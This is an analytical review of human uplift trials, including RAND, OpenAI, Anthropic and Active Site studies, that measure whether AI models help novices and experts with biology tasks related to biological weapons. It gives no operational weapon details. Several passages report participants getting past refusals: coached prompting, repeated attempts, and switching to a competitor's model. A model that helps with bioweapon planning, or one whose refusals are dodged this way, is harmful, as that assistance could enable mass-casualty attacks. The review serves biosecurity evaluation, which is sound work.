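The participants' notes show both skepticism towards the models and reliance on them. About 83% mentioned checking what a model told them, and 52% expressed uncertainty about which model to believe. One VCT participant noticed that Claude and Gemini contradicted each other, suspected Claude had overlooked the possibility that several options were correct, and searched elsewhere to settle it. A participant on the human pathogens test dealt with difficulties by relying on the model or moving on, and reported no weaknesses in any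 of the models. Around 80% asked a model directly for the answer at some point.

Zhang and colleagues found that participants who deferred more to the models tended to score higher, which suggests that participants lost more points by relying on the models too little than by relying on them too much. This is likely on a hard test. Suppose a model answers half the questions correctly, and a user who rejects its answer finds the right one 5% of the time, roughly the control arm's score on the VCT. A user who always follows the model would score 50%, while one who rejects half its answers at random would score 27.5%, close to what participants scored in molecular biology.

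Even a user who keeps 90% of the model's right answers and rejects 90% of its wrong ones scores only 47.5%, slightly less than a user who accepts every answer, because the replacement answers are nearly always wrong. If access to a second model raised the share of correct replacements to 30%, the careful user would score 60%.

Test-takers get no credit for spotting an error unless they also correct it, but in a laboratory, spotting it can save a week's work and a batch of materials. Deferring to the model raised scores in this trial but could therefore do harm in a laboratory, and the trial cannot show whether the benefit would outweigh the harm.

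Participants were also overconfident. When they reported complete confidence, they were right about 45% of the time with models and 35% without. Zhang and colleagues describe the group with models as better calibrated because its answers were more accurate at the same stated confidence. But people with models also reported very high confidence much more often, so they may well have submitted more wrong answers that they felt certain about.

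Some of the evidence on behaviour is weak. A language model read the participants' notes and assigned labels such as "major error correction". It assigned "LLM refusal" to 22% of participants in the control condition, who had no access to a model. The statistical adjustment also raises doubts. In the adjusted results, access to models increased signs of feeling overwhelmed by 39.5 percentage points, but the simple counts show such signs in 10.4% of participants with models and 20.6% of those without. Zhang and colleagues warn against comparing the simple counts between conditions, but a reversal that large is still a reason to distrust the adjusted effects. These include a 37-point rise in error correction, which the study offers as a possible explanation for the models' benefit.

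### How much capability went unused

In molecular biology, the model alone outscored the novices who had models by 23.9 percentage points. On LAB-Bench, the gap was 18.3 points. Zhang and colleagues conclude that users were not eliciting the models' best performance.

Some direct evidence supports this. Participants could use Gemini's Deep Research, a tool that searches the web at length and writes a report, but used it on only 37.5% of tasks. One LAB-Bench participant complained that models had no current internet access. On Humanity's Last Exam, another found that a model looked for the best answers when the task required all the possible ones. Clearer instructions might have fixed that. The same misunderstanding would earn no credit on the VCT, where a partly correct selection scores zero.

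The size of the gap is much less certain. Both tests appear to compare users with the best model, which nobody could have identified before seeing the scores. On Humanity's Last Exam, the best model scored twice the average, so a novice who picked a model at random would, on average, only match the average score, even with perfect questions and complete trust in the answers. On the human pathogens test, where the discussion gives the average model score, there was no gap between that average and the novices. But participants had several models, and a skilled user might have combined their answers to beat any one of them. The best model's score is therefore a reasonable estimate of what was available, though falling short of it isn't necessarily the user's fault.

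The results are also uncertain because only ten people supplied all the human answers on the six short-answer benchmarks. One unusually sceptical or trusting person could noticeably move an average, and adding questions would not have solved this. The ten may also have been better than ordinary novices at using models. Scale Labs, Scale AI's research group, acknowledges in its summary that some participants in both cohorts had experience in evaluating language models and writing prompts. One control participant mentioned relying on past laboratory work. People without such advantages might use less of a model's capability.

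The trial's published comparison uses final scores, which also don't show whether wrong answers came from bad questions or bad judgement. When a participant submitted a wrong answer, the right one may never have appeared in the chat, or the participant may have seen it and rejected it. Better prompting would help only in the first case. The researchers logged nearly all the messages, so they could have counted how often each happened.

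### Criticism of the biology trial

*Novice Uplift?*, a blog post written with the help of several chatbots, makes four main criticisms: accuracy remained low even with models, most tasks were too harmless to provide much evidence about weapons, the cohorts were small and uneven, and the study didn't track whether people changed models after a refusal.

The point about low accuracy is weaker than it looks, since specialists also score low on the VCT. The point about harmless tasks is stronger, particularly against the study's claim about safeguards. Zhang and colleagues report that 89.6% of participants had little difficulty getting sensitive information, and conclude that current safeguards barely mitigate dangerous use. But SecureBio had left overtly hazardous material out of the VCT, so the test contained little that safeguards should block.

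The 89.6% figure is the share of participants whose notes contained no complaint about getting past safeguards, but the form had no question about refusals. The number of people counted is also unclear. The percentages reported for the model condition fit a total of 77 (69 of 77 is 89.6%), and no total of 57 or less can produce them all, so the study probably counted some people more than once.

The results do support a more modest claim about safeguards, that one developer's refusals may achieve little if a competitor's model will answer. Two of the four models tested alone refused most or all of Long-Form Virology, yet participants with access to several models still worked through it. To find out how often participants got an answer from one model after another refused, the researchers would need the record of model switching requested in the blog post.

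The commentary *From Protocol to Pipette* compares the study with the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues and concludes that the intellectual barriers to dangerous biology are falling faster than the physical ones. It recommends testing a scenario that neither trial covered, in which a novice designs an experiment with AI and a trained technician or an automated laboratory carries it out. The on-screen evidence for that scenario is mixed. Models helped people program simulated laboratory robots but made no clear difference on Long-Form Virology, the longest design task.

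### A trial of medical advice

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, by Bean, Payne and colleagues, is the clearest parallel outside biology. It tested whether chatbots helped people in the UK decide what to do about an illness. The study was much larger, with 1,298 participants, and its researchers did examine the chats. It appeared in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026, but the participants took part between August and October 2024.

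Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about common conditions and agreed on the right response to each, on a five-step scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. The researchers randomly assigned participants to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control arm, where they could use any source they would normally use at home. Most control participants used a search engine or went straight to a trusted site such as the National Health Service's. Each arm produced 600 responses.

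Working alone from the full scenarios, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right response 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right response in less than 44.2%. They were no better than the control arm at choosing a response and worse at naming conditions, where the control arm's odds of success were 1.76 times as high. If a third of the people with models named a relevant condition, that ratio implies that about 47% of the control arm did.

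The models mentioned a relevant condition in 65.7% to 73.2% of conversations, depending on the model. On average, a relevant condition appeared in about 95% of cases when the model worked alone, 69% of conversations, and about 34% of users' final answers. In the formula, these figures imply roughly 0.72 for asking and 0.50 for recognising and following the answer. The 0.50 is probably too high, because some users would have named a relevant condition without the model's help.

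Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the user's opening message left out information the model needed, and in nine of those the user never supplied it. One person with symptoms of gallstones didn't say where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. In another scenario, two people described a severe headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. GPT-4o told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Only the second person had said the headache came on suddenly, which a layperson may not realise is worth mentioning, though Bean and colleagues treat the different answers as an example of inconsistency in the model.

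Users also had trouble choosing among the models' suggestions. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Users listed an average of 1.33 conditions in their final answers, of which 38.7% were correct. Picking from the models' suggestions at random would have done almost as well. Telling these users to trust the models more would not have helped much, because they couldn't tell which suggestions were correct.

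The 60-point gap in naming conditions probably exaggerates the unused capability. An answer counted as correct if it included any relevant condition, with no penalty for wrong ones, so a model that listed several possibilities had more chances to be right than a person who listed one. Only one answer was allowed when choosing a response, and the gap was about 13 points, which wasn't statistically significant for Llama 3. The researchers also added the tests of models alone after registering their plan for the human trial.

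Even with the smaller gap, the medical trial's results differ from the biology study's. On the human pathogens test, novices gained about 31 percentage points from using the models and matched the average model's score. In the medical trial, people gained nothing from using models that did better on their own. Part of the difference comes from what people could use instead of AI. People in the UK can consult a free public website written for patients, while biology novices who searched for help with specialist questions found papers they couldn't understand.

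### Simulated users

Trials like these are slow and expensive, so researchers may want to replace the participants with a second language model. Bean and colleagues tried this by having GPT-4o play the patient in 300 conversations. They gave it a scenario, told it that it had no medical knowledge and should use everyday language, and let it consult each of the three models.

The simulated patients chose the right response 57.3% of the time and named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, doing much better than the real participants on both measures. Their results also varied far less. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right response or none did.

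The simulation was also a poor guide to which scenarios people would find difficult. For the choice of response, scenarios that scored ten points higher in the simulation scored only two to three points higher on average among real users, depending on the model. For naming conditions, there was no detectable relationship. These estimates are imprecise because there were only ten scenarios per model, and they could have missed a moderate relationship. The difference in average scores is more convincing. GPT-4o can use simple words when instructed to, but its medical knowledge probably still leads it to include the symptoms that matter. A simulated novice in a biology trial could have the same unfair advantage.

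Medical exam questions were no better as a substitute. The researchers scored the models on 236 questions about the conditions in the scenarios, and these scores were largely unrelated to how well people did with the same models. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions while its users scored below 20%.

All three models are now old, and Bean and colleagues describe their results as a lower bound on what newer ones could do. But the models named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases when given the full scenario, so better medical knowledge alone could have added only about five points to that score. A larger improvement for users would have to come from the conversation, such as a follow-up question about whether the headache came on suddenly.

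## Planning trials with users of different expertise

Short questions leave out much of what a weapons project would demand, such as putting steps in the right order and noticing when one is missing. In a planning trial, participants write a complete plan or laboratory protocol, some with a model and some without, and experts grade the result, but nobody carries it out. Participants have ranged from teams without a biologist to people with PhDs in the field, so these trials are the main evidence on how a user's expertise changes uplift.

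### Two studies from 2024

The first was a RAND study using models from the summer of 2023. Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024), in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, had twelve teams of three researchers play malicious groups planning a biological attack. Each team was meant to include a strategist, someone with biology experience and someone who knew language models well. In each of four scenarios, one team had only the internet and two others also had a model, a different one for each team. Each member could spend up to 80 hours over seven weeks.

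Four biologists and four security experts graded the plans on a scale from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). The biologists scored biological feasibility, *B*, and the security experts scored operational feasibility, *O*. The final score was the geometric mean, √(*B* × *O*), which penalises a plan that is strong on one measure and very weak on the other. One team scored 4.50 for operations but 1.25 for biology, so its final score was 2.37, compared with 2.88 under an ordinary average.

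Teams with models averaged 3.30 and internet-only teams averaged 3.52. The difference was far from statistically significant, and no plan came close to being workable. But the published scores imply a margin of error of about one point either way, so the study could not rule out that a model adds 0.8 points, more than a fifth of the internet-only teams' average.

The second study, OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), tested individuals. Fifty were experts with PhDs and professional laboratory experience, and 50 were students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group had GPT-4 and the internet, and the other half had only the internet. Everyone had up to five hours for five research tasks, each about a different stage of making a biological threat. Graders who did not know which participants had used the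 model scored the answers for accuracy on a 10-point scale.

Access to GPT-4 raised the average accuracy score by 0.88 points for experts and 0.25 for students. Neither gain was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for the number of comparisons it made. That correction reduces the risk of false alarms, but OpenAI pointed out that in a safety test, missing a danger may do far more harm than raising a false alarm.

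### How refusals change the result

RAND gave its teams a two-page introduction to language models, including advice on prompting and getting past refusals, but the models' safeguards stayed in place. One model refused so many detailed questions that its users went back to search engines. The other answered more readily, though sometimes only after four or five attempts, and its users then had to check its answers.

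Mouton and colleagues think the refusals probably explain why teams with the first model scored about the same as teams without one, but they still conclude that attack planning was beyond the models' capability. Their trial can't support that conclusion, because a model that refuses to answer may still be capable of answering. They measured how much help these teams could get from models with safeguards in the time available.

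OpenAI trained its participants in prompting, warned them about common model errors and let them practise. It also gave the experts a research version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly. The students had the standard version and spent a noticeable amount of time trying to get around its refusals.

This difference could change the measured uplift even if the two groups were equally skilled. Let *g* be the gain in points from a model that answers everything, *r* the share of that gain lost to refusals, and *c* the points lost because arguing with the model takes time from the task. Then

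measured uplift = *g* × (1 − *r*) − *c*.

Suppose *g* is 0.9, refusals remove half of it, and the lost time lowers scores by 0.2 points. The measured uplift is then 0.25, the same as the students' gain. A group whose model never refused would gain 0.9, almost the same as the experts' gain. If *c* is large enough, a model that would help a great deal without safeguards can lower its users' scores.

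Refusals in the OpenAI study were probably less damaging than in this example. A text search found refusals or technical errors in about 10% of student conversations and 1% of expert ones. If refusals removed 10% of a 0.9-point gain, 0.81 points would remain, before counting any lost time. However, a few refusals on the most important questions could remove more than 10% of the gain. The research version, which the experts used, also differed from the standard version in other ways. In one example, it listed 18 items where the standard version listed 10. The study therefore can't show whether the experts gained more because they knew more biology or because they had a better model. With 25 people in each arm, the difference between the two gains may also be due to chance.

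A trial with safeguards on is a poor basis for deciding whether a product needs them, since its result already depends on having them.

### Anthropic's trials

Anthropic removed the safeguards for its 2025 trial of Claude Opus 4. Participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, using basic internet resources either alone or with Claude. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), an entry in the non-profit's review of AI companies, each group had 8 to 10 people hired through Sepal AI and Mercor, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. Anthropic reported that participants with the Claude 4 models, especially Opus 4, scored much higher and made substantially fewer critical errors than the control group.

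Vaccaro and colleagues, who collected published results of this kind, list an uplift ratio of 2.5 for Opus 4. In the same trial, the ratios were 1.7 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 1.5 for the older Sonnet 3.7, neither statistically significant. But Anthropic's earlier trial for the release of Sonnet 3.7, also about acquisition plans, found a significant ratio of 2.1. The gap between the two Sonnet 3.7 results is about as large as the differences between models that such trials are meant to detect.

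These are ratios of average scores, so 2.5 does not mean that people with Claude succeeded 2.5 times as often. The control arm's score limits how high the ratio can go. If the maximum score is 100% and the control arm averages 40%, the ratio can't exceed 2.5. Vaccaro and colleagues give a ratio of 5 as an example of the smallest effect a safety trial should be designed to detect. On a scale capped at 100%, the ratio can reach 5 only if the control arm averages 20% or less. A better-informed control group could therefore make a model look safer even if the plans people write with it stay the same.

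For Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic switched to PhD-level biologists without weapons expertise and gave them a more specialised task: writing a full protocol for a difficult virology procedure that was already published. Ten participants had the model and eleven did not. Vaccaro and colleagues list the ratio as 1.97.

The company used the task again for Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model from April 2026. Of the 28 biologists who took part, 6 had only the internet, 10 had Claude Opus 4.6 and 12 had Mythos Preview. They had 16 hours over three days. Mythos Preview also did the task five times with additional tools and no human user. Graders used a 96-point rubric and checked for 18 critical failures, any one of which would ruin the procedure.

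Anthropic reports that biologists using Mythos Preview wrote significantly better protocols than the control arm. Their protocols averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for users of Opus 4.6 and 5.6 for users of the older Opus 4.5 in the previous trial. Opus 4.6 is unlikely to have less relevant knowledge than Opus 4.5, but users of Opus 4.5 had four days instead of three, and with about ten people per group, a difference of one failure could easily be chance. Anthropic states that the Mythos Preview version had no safeguards but does not say this of the Opus 4.6 version, so refusals may explain some of the difference between those two groups.

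Mythos Preview alone averaged 4.0 critical failures, slightly fewer than the biologists who used it. On the rubric, its five protocols scored between the 50th and 83rd percentiles of the biologists' protocols. A typical PhD biologist therefore added nothing measurable to the model's work, though the best few users wrote better protocols than it did in any of its runs. The biologists left little of the model's capability unused on this task, whereas Zhang and colleagues found gaps of around 20 percentage points between novices and models on two of their benchmarks. The biologists may have asked better questions than those novices, or the model may have needed little guidance to write a protocol.

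No participant's protocol was complete. Anthropic had decided in advance to treat an average below 1.8 critical failures as notable. If the 18 failures were equally likely and independent, an average of 1.8 would mean that about 15% of protocols had none at all. At 4.3 the figure would be 0.7%, and at 6.6 about 0.03%. So cutting the average by a third could make a flawless protocol more than twenty times as likely while leaving it very rare. These percentages are only illustrative, because real errors tend to cluster in the weaker protocols, but they show why the best protocols deserve as much attention as the average.

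Anthropic also gave ten PhD-level biologists up to 16 hours with Mythos Preview to devise a plan for a catastrophic biological agent. Outside experts judged that no plan was both highly uplifted and likely to succeed. In some cases, the participant proposed an unworkable idea and the model elaborated on it without questioning the premise. Better writing might raise such a plan's rubric score without making the plan workable.

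### Does expertise raise or lower the gain?

Experts could benefit either more or less from a model than novices do. They can ask more precise questions and catch more of the model's mistakes, which should increase the benefit, but they also know more already, so the model has less to add.

Suppose a person can do a share *b* of the necessary steps without a model, and that the model helps only with the rest. Using the links from the first section (asking, answering and following), the gain is

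(1 − *b*) × *q* × *m* × *f*.

In the following invented example, the model answers 80% of usable questions correctly for everyone.

| | Steps done alone | User links together | Gain from the model | Total with the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 10% | 0.30 | 22 points | 32% |
| Trained biologist | 50% | 0.80 | 32 points | 82% |
| Specialist | 80% | 0.80 | 13 points | 93% |

The trained biologist gains the most points, but the novice has by far the largest relative gain, with an aided score more than three times the unaided one. Two studies could therefore produce different answers about who benefits most only because one reports points and the other reports ratios. The specialist gains the least on both measures but still ends up with the best plan.

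The real trials are hard to compare for the same reason, and because they used different tasks and models.

| Trial | Participants | Number with and without a model | Result with a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouton and colleagues | Mixed teams | 8 and 4 teams | 0.22 points lower, on a scale of 1 to 9 |
| OpenAI | Students | 25 and 25 | 0.25 points higher out of 10 |
| OpenAI | Experts | 25 and 25 | 0.88 points higher out of 10 |
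| Anthropic, Opus 4 | Hired participants | 8 to 10 in each group | 2.5 times the score |
| Anthropic, Opus 4.5 | PhD-level biologists | 10 and 11 | 1.97 times the score |

Only the OpenAI study compared students and experts on the same tasks, and OpenAI gave the two groups different versions of the model. On two of the five tasks, students with GPT-4 matched experts without it. But the students were more educated and experienced than OpenAI had intended, and the company declined to draw strong conclusions from comparing the groups.

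RAND's study included three extra teams with models, all on the same scenario. Two had operational experience but little knowledge of biology or language models. They scored 2.12 and 1.25, below all three of the mixed teams on that scenario. The third team had experts in language models but nobody with biology or operational experience, and it scored 5.24, the highest in the study. Two things weaken this score as evidence that user proficiency matters. Chat logs and interviews indicated that the team's biology score came mainly from diligent reading of scientific papers. Graders also did not discuss its plan as a group, a step that lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. None of the three teams had a counterpart without a model, so their scores cannot show how much the models helped.

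Later evidence comes from exercises that Anthropic ran with Claude Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1. In June 2026, Anthropic described an exercise in which six PhD-level biologists each worked with an expert in language models on a defence against a hypothetical crop disease. Three were plant disease specialists and three were general microbiologists. Two of the three generalist teams beat every specialist team on scientific quality and feasibility. Anthropic took this to suggest that access to Mythos 5 had cancelled out the specialists' advantage.

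That is weak evidence, because there were only six teams. If specialists and generalists were equally good, generalists would take the top two places by chance one time in five. The exercise also had no arm without the model, so the size of the specialists' advantage without it is unknown. When Anthropic repeated the exercise with Mythos 5.1, using two specialist and three generalist teams, the specialists did slightly better, though graders could not reliably tell specialists' plans from generalists'. The specialists' contributions included noticing a trade-off between resistance genes that the model hadn't flagged.

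Both exercises suggest that a model can make up for much of the expertise a biologist lacks in another branch of biology. They reveal little about novices, because every team had a PhD biologist and an expert at using the model.

Several observations suggest that users still need some expertise to get good results. Anthropic's own science fellows, testing Mythos 5.1, found that they had to use their subject knowledge to ask questions that drew out useful information. Anthropic also observed that users who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its errors, while others carried them into their plans. In chemistry tests of Mythos 5, users with more expertise got more out of the model, but non-experts using it still did significantly better than a control group with only internet access.

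However, several of the experts who tested Mythos Preview independently concluded that it "helps most where the user knows least". One of them cautioned that this impression might partly come from failing to recognise errors outside one's own field. A biologist may feel more helped by a confident but flawed answer about unfamiliar chemistry than a chemist would, because the chemist can see the errors.

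General scientific training does not always prevent users from being misled by a model's invented information. Esvelt (2025), in *Foundation models may exhibit staged progression in novel CBRN threat disclosure*, asked graduate-trained biologists to predict the consequences of an unfamiliar engineered organism. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) Those who used a language model did slightly worse than those who did not, though the difference was not statistically significant. Some of the information the model invented misled its users. The relevant expertise here is knowledge of the particular problem, which a biology degree may not provide.

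These results suggest that expertise helps people use a model well, mainly by improving their questions and helping them catch errors. They don't establish that experts gain more than novices. The novices in the trial by Zhang and colleagues gained over 20 percentage points on the VCT, having started with almost no knowledge of the material. Testing whether experts gain more would require a trial that gives novices, trained biologists and specialists the same tasks and the same version of a model, with a control arm for each group.

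### What a graded plan measures

A rubric makes grading more consistent, but it also gives higher scores to people who write down more of what they find. OpenAI found that participants with GPT-4 tended to write longer, more detailed answers, and suggested that people using only the internet may have found relevant details without recording them. Part of the gain in completeness could therefore come from better note-taking. The same problem affects tests of the model alone. Mythos 5 scored 0.77 on one automated protocol task, while the earlier Opus 4.7 scored 0.82. Anthropic attributed the drop to shorter answers that skipped small steps that earned points on the rubric.

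Expert graders can also disagree widely. Anthropic described Opus 4's scores on a separate set of weapons knowledge questions as unreliable because people had graded them, even though the graders were experts with a rubric for each question. When three chemistry experts rated the help they got from Mythos 5.1 on a scale of 0 to 4, two found it comparable to consulting a knowledgeable specialist and the third gave it 0. In RAND's study, the graders' discussion changed the average score by more than twice as much as access to a model did.

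These judgements strongly influence release decisions. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside critique of how Anthropic assessed the model's chemical and biological risk, agrees that the model probably does not reach the company's threshold for novel weapons. It objects that the conclusion depends too heavily on subjective ratings, possibly from fewer than ten experts, with no sign that an outside organisation had checked them. The critique is right that more graders would help. A comparison with people who lack the model would also help, because someone rating how much a model helped has to guess what they would have done without it.

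The choice of grader also matters. Most of the specialists who tested Mythos Preview judged that the plans they had developed with it had only narrow gaps, while independent graders found serious flaws in the PhD-level biologists' plans. Anthropic treats this contrast as a sign that the model multiplies existing expertise. That is plausible, but the contrast may partly reflect the grading, since the specialists were judging plans they had helped to write.

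Small samples make the results harder to interpret. With ten people in each arm, a trial has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the average participant with a model would outscore about 90% of the control arm. A model could therefore be considerably more helpful than the internet and still produce a null result. When a trial this small does find a significant effect, the estimate is likely to be too high, because only a large observed difference would be significant.

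Participants also lack an attacker's motives. They are researchers or hired workers with a deadline, and they can do a half-hearted job without losing much. One of RAND's four internet-only teams used the first page of its plan to dispute the premise of its scenario, and it scored lowest of the four. Leaving out that scenario would change the models' average effect from −0.22 to about −0.56. In OpenAI's study, a small share of the people with access to GPT-4 never used it. Someone determined to cause harm might persist for much longer than any of these trials allowed, but might also be less capable than the people researchers recruit.

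A plan also has to be carried out in the laboratory. Anthropic emphasises that even a perfect score on its virology protocol would leave a significant gap between plan and result, because the work is difficult for experts. However, a critical error in a protocol doesn't necessarily end a project, since the user may discover it in the laboratory and try again. Planning trials stop before laboratory work begins, which is one reason the UK AI Security Institute and others have taken novices into laboratories.

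## Laboratory trials with novices

In the summer of 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience spent eight weeks in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, trying to teach themselves molecular biology. About half had AI models to help. Active Site, a research non-profit, ran the trial, and Hong and colleagues reported it in February 2026. It was the largest and longest study of its kind, and it tested how well participants could carry out physical laboratory work, which on-screen trials leave out.

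### How the trial worked

Most participants were undergraduates, and half studied a biological science. The two arms averaged 4.4 and 5.0 out of 30 on a survey of laboratory experience. Everyone took a four-hour course on using AI models before learning which arm they were in. The course included practice in writing prompts, uploading images and dealing with invented answers, and none of its examples came from the trial's tasks.

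An independent statistician then randomly assigned 77 people to use models as well as the internet and 76 to use only the internet. The first group could switch among the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The safety classifiers, separate programs that block dangerous conversations, were off. This removed one cause of the refusals that complicated the early planning trials, although a model can also refuse because of its training. The group with models gained access to GPT-5 when it came out, about two weeks before the trial ended, so the models being tested changed during the trial.

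The control arm could use search engines, videos, textbooks and scientific papers, and could read online forums but not post questions. The researchers blocked AI tools on the network, including the AI summaries in search results. Four people in this arm later admitted to using AI occasionally, and leaving them out did not change any conclusion.

There were five tasks, all harmless:

- micropipetting, which means measuring very small volumes of liquid accurately
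- cell culture, keeping human cells alive and growing
- molecular cloning, joining pieces of DNA into small circular molecules
- virus production, making a harmless virus that cannot copy itself
- RNA quantification, measuring how much of a particular RNA a sample contains.

The core sequence of tasks was cell culture, cloning and virus production, which together resemble the main steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The main outcome was whether a participant completed all three. For each task, the researchers stated a goal but gave no instructions. Participants had to find a method, choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and work out how to use the equipment. They could try as often as they liked during 39 four-hour sessions (156 hours in total).

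The assessors did not know which participants had used a model. Participants submitted samples under secret codes, and two couriers with no other role in the assessment mixed samples from both arms before handing them over. Instruments measured most outcomes, so the results depended much less on graders' opinions than the results of the planning trials did. However, participants knew which arm they were in, which could have affected their effort.

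### The results

| Outcome | Internet only (76 people) | With models (77 people) | Risk ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5 (6.6%) | 4 (5.2%) | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |
| Micropipetting | 59 (77.6%) | 63 (81.8%) | 1.05 (0.89–1.25) |
| Cell culture | 42 (55.3%) | 53 (68.8%) | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) |
| Molecular cloning | 14 (18.4%) | 12 (15.6%) | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) |
| Virus production | 9 (11.8%) | 14 (18.2%) | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) |
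| RNA quantification | 5 (6.6%) | 8 (10.4%) | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) |

The 95% interval gives the range of true ratios that fit the data reasonably well. Every interval in the table includes 1, so none of the differences is statistically significant.

Cell culture came closest to a significant result, with a P value of 0.059. If models made no difference, chance would give the group with models a lead at least this large about 6% of the time, just above the usual cut-off of 5%. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the P value was 0.025. That is significant by itself, but the researchers tested five tasks without correcting for the number of tests. With five independent tests and no real effects, the chance of at least one significant result is about 23%. The evidence for a benefit in cell culture is therefore moderate, though participants with models also finished that task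 sooner and in fewer attempts.

More than half of the control arm succeeded at cell culture with neither a teacher nor AI, though the researchers had expected few novices to manage it. The task requires sterile handling and the ability to judge whether cells look healthy, skills that people normally learn from a mentor. The result supports the view of Jia, Bostock and Mak that some of what the biosecurity debate calls tacit knowledge is fairly easy to learn.

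### Why nine completions prove little

Only nine people completed the core sequence, five in the control arm and four with models. If two more people with models had finished, their rate would have been 7.8%, and models would have appeared to help slightly. For the difference to be statistically significant, 13 people with models would have had to finish, which is more than two and a half times the control arm's success rate.

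The interval is wide because the trial had so few completions. If the true success rate without models is 6.6%, a risk ratio between 0.24 and 2.62 means that the rate with models could be anywhere from about 1.6% to 17%. Models could therefore be a serious hindrance, or they could help an extra ten people in every hundred succeed. The researchers calculate that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

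The main result is sensitive to which people completed which tasks. Only people who had succeeded at cell culture could attempt virus production, so anyone who finished both virus production and cloning had completed the sequence. In the control arm, nine people produced the virus, and five of them also finished cloning. With models, 14 people produced the virus, but only four of them also finished cloning. People with models had five more completions in virus production and only two fewer in cloning, but they came out behind on the combined measure because fewer of the successes belonged to the same people.

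The trial does provide evidence against a very large effect. The interval for the core sequence is well below a ratio of 5, which Vaccaro and colleagues used as their example of a minimum effect to detect. Hong and colleagues conclude that the models of mid-2025 "did not substantially increase" novices' completion of complex procedures. That conclusion is reasonable if "substantially" means fivefold, but the trial cannot rule out a doubling.

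### The pooled estimate

The researchers combined the results from all five tasks in one statistical model, which allowed for differences in participants' skill and for the possibility that AI helped more on some tasks than on others. When a task had few successes, the model moved the estimate for that task towards the average for the other tasks. This reduces the influence of one or two lucky participants, but it assumes that the tasks have something in common.

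From this analysis, Hong and colleagues estimate that a novice with AI would be 1.42 times as likely to complete a typical task of this kind, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. A credible interval has a more direct meaning than the intervals in the table: given the data and the model's assumptions, there is a 95% probability that the true ratio lies within it. The analysis puts the probability of any benefit at 85.5%, so there is about a one-in-seven chance that models made no difference or did harm. For the core sequence, the estimate is 1.32, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.35. (The upper limit of 2.62 matches the one for the main result in the table only by coincidence.)

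The estimate of 1.42 is the best single summary of the trial, but it is less reliable than the main result. The researchers chose the analysis after seeing how few people had finished, and they had only five tasks from which to judge how much the effect varies between them. A "typical task" is also hard to define when success rates in the control arm ranged from 7% to 78%. If everyone with a model had succeeded, the ratio would have been only 1.29 for micropipetting but 15 for RNA quantification.

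### Speed and partial progress

Participants with models succeeded at cell culture about six days earlier on average than the control group, counting those who never succeeded as taking the full length of the task. Half of the group with models had succeeded by day 31, and half of the control group by day 45. In micropipetting, half of the group with models had succeeded after about two days and half of the control group after about three, but this difference was significant in only one of the researchers' two statistical tests. There was no clear difference in speed on the other tasks.

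The researchers also divided the last four tasks into 22 steps and counted how many people in each arm reached each one. The group with models was ahead on 21 of them, all except the final step of cloning. (In its shorter account, Active Site counts 16 of 17.) This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because everyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has passed the first four. If more people with models simply began a task, that group would probably be ahead on its later steps too.

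A further analysis avoids this problem by using only the furthest step each person reached. It estimates a probability of between 81% and 96%, depending on the task, that access to models helped people get further. That is good evidence of some help, but the size of the effect remains uncertain. The difference between the groups varied across the intermediate goals that the researchers had set in advance. Among people with models, 28.6% produced at least one acceptable piece of cloned DNA, compared with 23.7% of the control arm. For RNA quantification, the figures were 18.2% and 9.2%, and for virus production both were about 13%.

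Some of the advantage that people with models had in virus production probably came from their greater success at cell culture. More of them succeeded at cell culture, and did so sooner, so more of them could attempt virus production and had time to repeat it. Among those who succeeded at cell culture, 26% of the group with models and 21% of the control arm went on to produce the virus. That is a ratio of about 1.2, compared with 1.5 for all participants. This comparison is no longer fully random, because it selects people by how well they did.

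### What the tasks left out

Even the nine people who completed the core sequence did not carry out a whole project, because the tasks were separate exercises and nobody had to use the product of one as the starting material for the next. The researchers had simplified the cloning and supplied the laboratory, equipment and materials. After the trial, but before anyone knew which arm had done better, they also lowered the required virus yield by 80%, because the small supplies made the original goal unrealistic.

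Other features made the work harder than it might be for a determined person. Participants could study only during sessions, could not ask anyone for advice, and had eight weeks to complete several tasks at once. RNA quantification did not become available until session 23. The 6% success rate is therefore a poor estimate of how often novices would succeed outside the trial, and could be too high or too low. The comparison between arms is more useful because both worked under the same conditions.

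### Two explanations

The same generation of models had outperformed specialists on written tests about laboratory problems. Hong and colleagues offer two main explanations for why that ability helped the participants so little.

The tests may overstate how useful a model is to novices, who cannot question it or judge its answers as well as the experts who write the tests can. Text may also be a poor way to teach manual skills. When asked which resources had helped, participants in both arms named YouTube more often than any single model.

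The other explanation is that these novices got less help from the models than they could have. Four hours of general training may not have been enough to prepare them to use a model well during eight weeks of laboratory work. A co-author of the trial, writing for METR, adds that other companies may need months to build tools that make a new model more useful. On this view, the trial underestimates what better-prepared novices could do with the same models.

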